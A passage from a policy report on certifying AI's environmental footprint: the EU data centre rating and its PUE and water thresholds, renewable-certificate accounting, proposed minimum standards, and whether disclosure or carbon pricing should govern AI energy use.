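The European label is the most ambitious of the disclosure rules. The Commission published it on 21 September 2026, subject to two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council. National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) gives the thresholds for the grades. *Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is a site's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. A site with a PUE of 1.15 or less gets an A, and one with a PUE above 1.9 gets a G. For water, an A requires at most 0.1 litres per kWh.

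PUE measures the efficiency of the building, not of the AI. Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatt-hours for computing and 20 for cooling and other overheads, which gives a PUE of 1.2. Its engineers then switch to a model that needs half as much computing. The energy used for computing falls to 50 megawatt-hours, but overheads fall only to 15 because some are fixed. The site now uses 65 megawatt-hours instead of 120, yet its PUE has worsened to 1.3.

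How to account for grid electricity is also disputed. Mondaq's *Data Centres* describes an earlier draft of the EU's data centre rating that would have counted a renewable-energy certificate only if the power was generated in the same electricity market zone and 15-minute period in which the data centre used it, wherever such detailed certificates exist. IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026) reports that the September version lets sites use annual certificates. A data centre could then run on coal power at night and offset that use on paper with solar power from a summer afternoon.

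A consultation on minimum standards for data centres closes on 14 December 2026. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* that a legislative proposal should follow in the second quarter of 2027. The options include a maximum PUE of 1.5 for existing sites by 2030, a cap of 0.4 litres of water per kWh, and fully renewable energy. Even these would limit waste per unit of computing, but not the total.

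### Product certificate or energy policy?

Thomas and colleagues want assurance to cover a system's environmental footprint, because otherwise a system could be labelled "ethical" while its supply chain pollutes rivers and its training runs on coal power. They doubt that buying carbon credits would make up for this. Mistral wants companies to be required to publish the footprint of training and of each answer, so that buyers can compare models. It also wants public agencies to consider model size when they buy. In its study, a model ten times as large had roughly ten times the impact. Mistral has a commercial interest in these proposals because it competes with companies that sell much larger models, but buyers do need such figures to choose an efficient model.

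One argument for leaving AI's footprint to energy and climate policy is that a tonne of CO2 does the same damage whether it comes from a chatbot or a clothes dryer. A carbon price covers both and lets people decide which uses are worth paying for. Hausfather estimates that running the same work on largely clean power would cut its emissions by about 90 percent, far more than one user could achieve by restraint. A developer that rents servers has little control over the grid. Where the law already caps emissions from power stations, as in the EU, saving electricity on AI may only free permits for other emitters.

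These are strong arguments against a pass mark for carbon per answer. Such a limit would also go out of date quickly. Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, so a limit based on the first month would have been 33 times too high by the last. A company could also meet any limit per answer while its total emissions grew.

These arguments are weaker against disclosure. Many countries have no effective carbon price, and a carbon price doesn't protect a town's water supply or the land around a mine. Developers also control much of the energy use, and Google attributes a 23-fold reduction to better models alone. Governments should therefore set the limits on emissions and on water in each region, and product certificates should supply the figures that buyers and governments need.

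For a chatbot, those figures would be the mean and median energy per answer for a stated model version, emissions by both methods of grid accounting, water use by site, and, separately, the total footprint of training. The certificate would also have to list what the figures leave out. An independent auditor would need access to the meters and the query counts, because outsiders can't check any of these numbers from the published averages. For the ship and the farm robot, the certificate should also set a pass mark, since their makers can control where the ship sails and where the pesticide lands.
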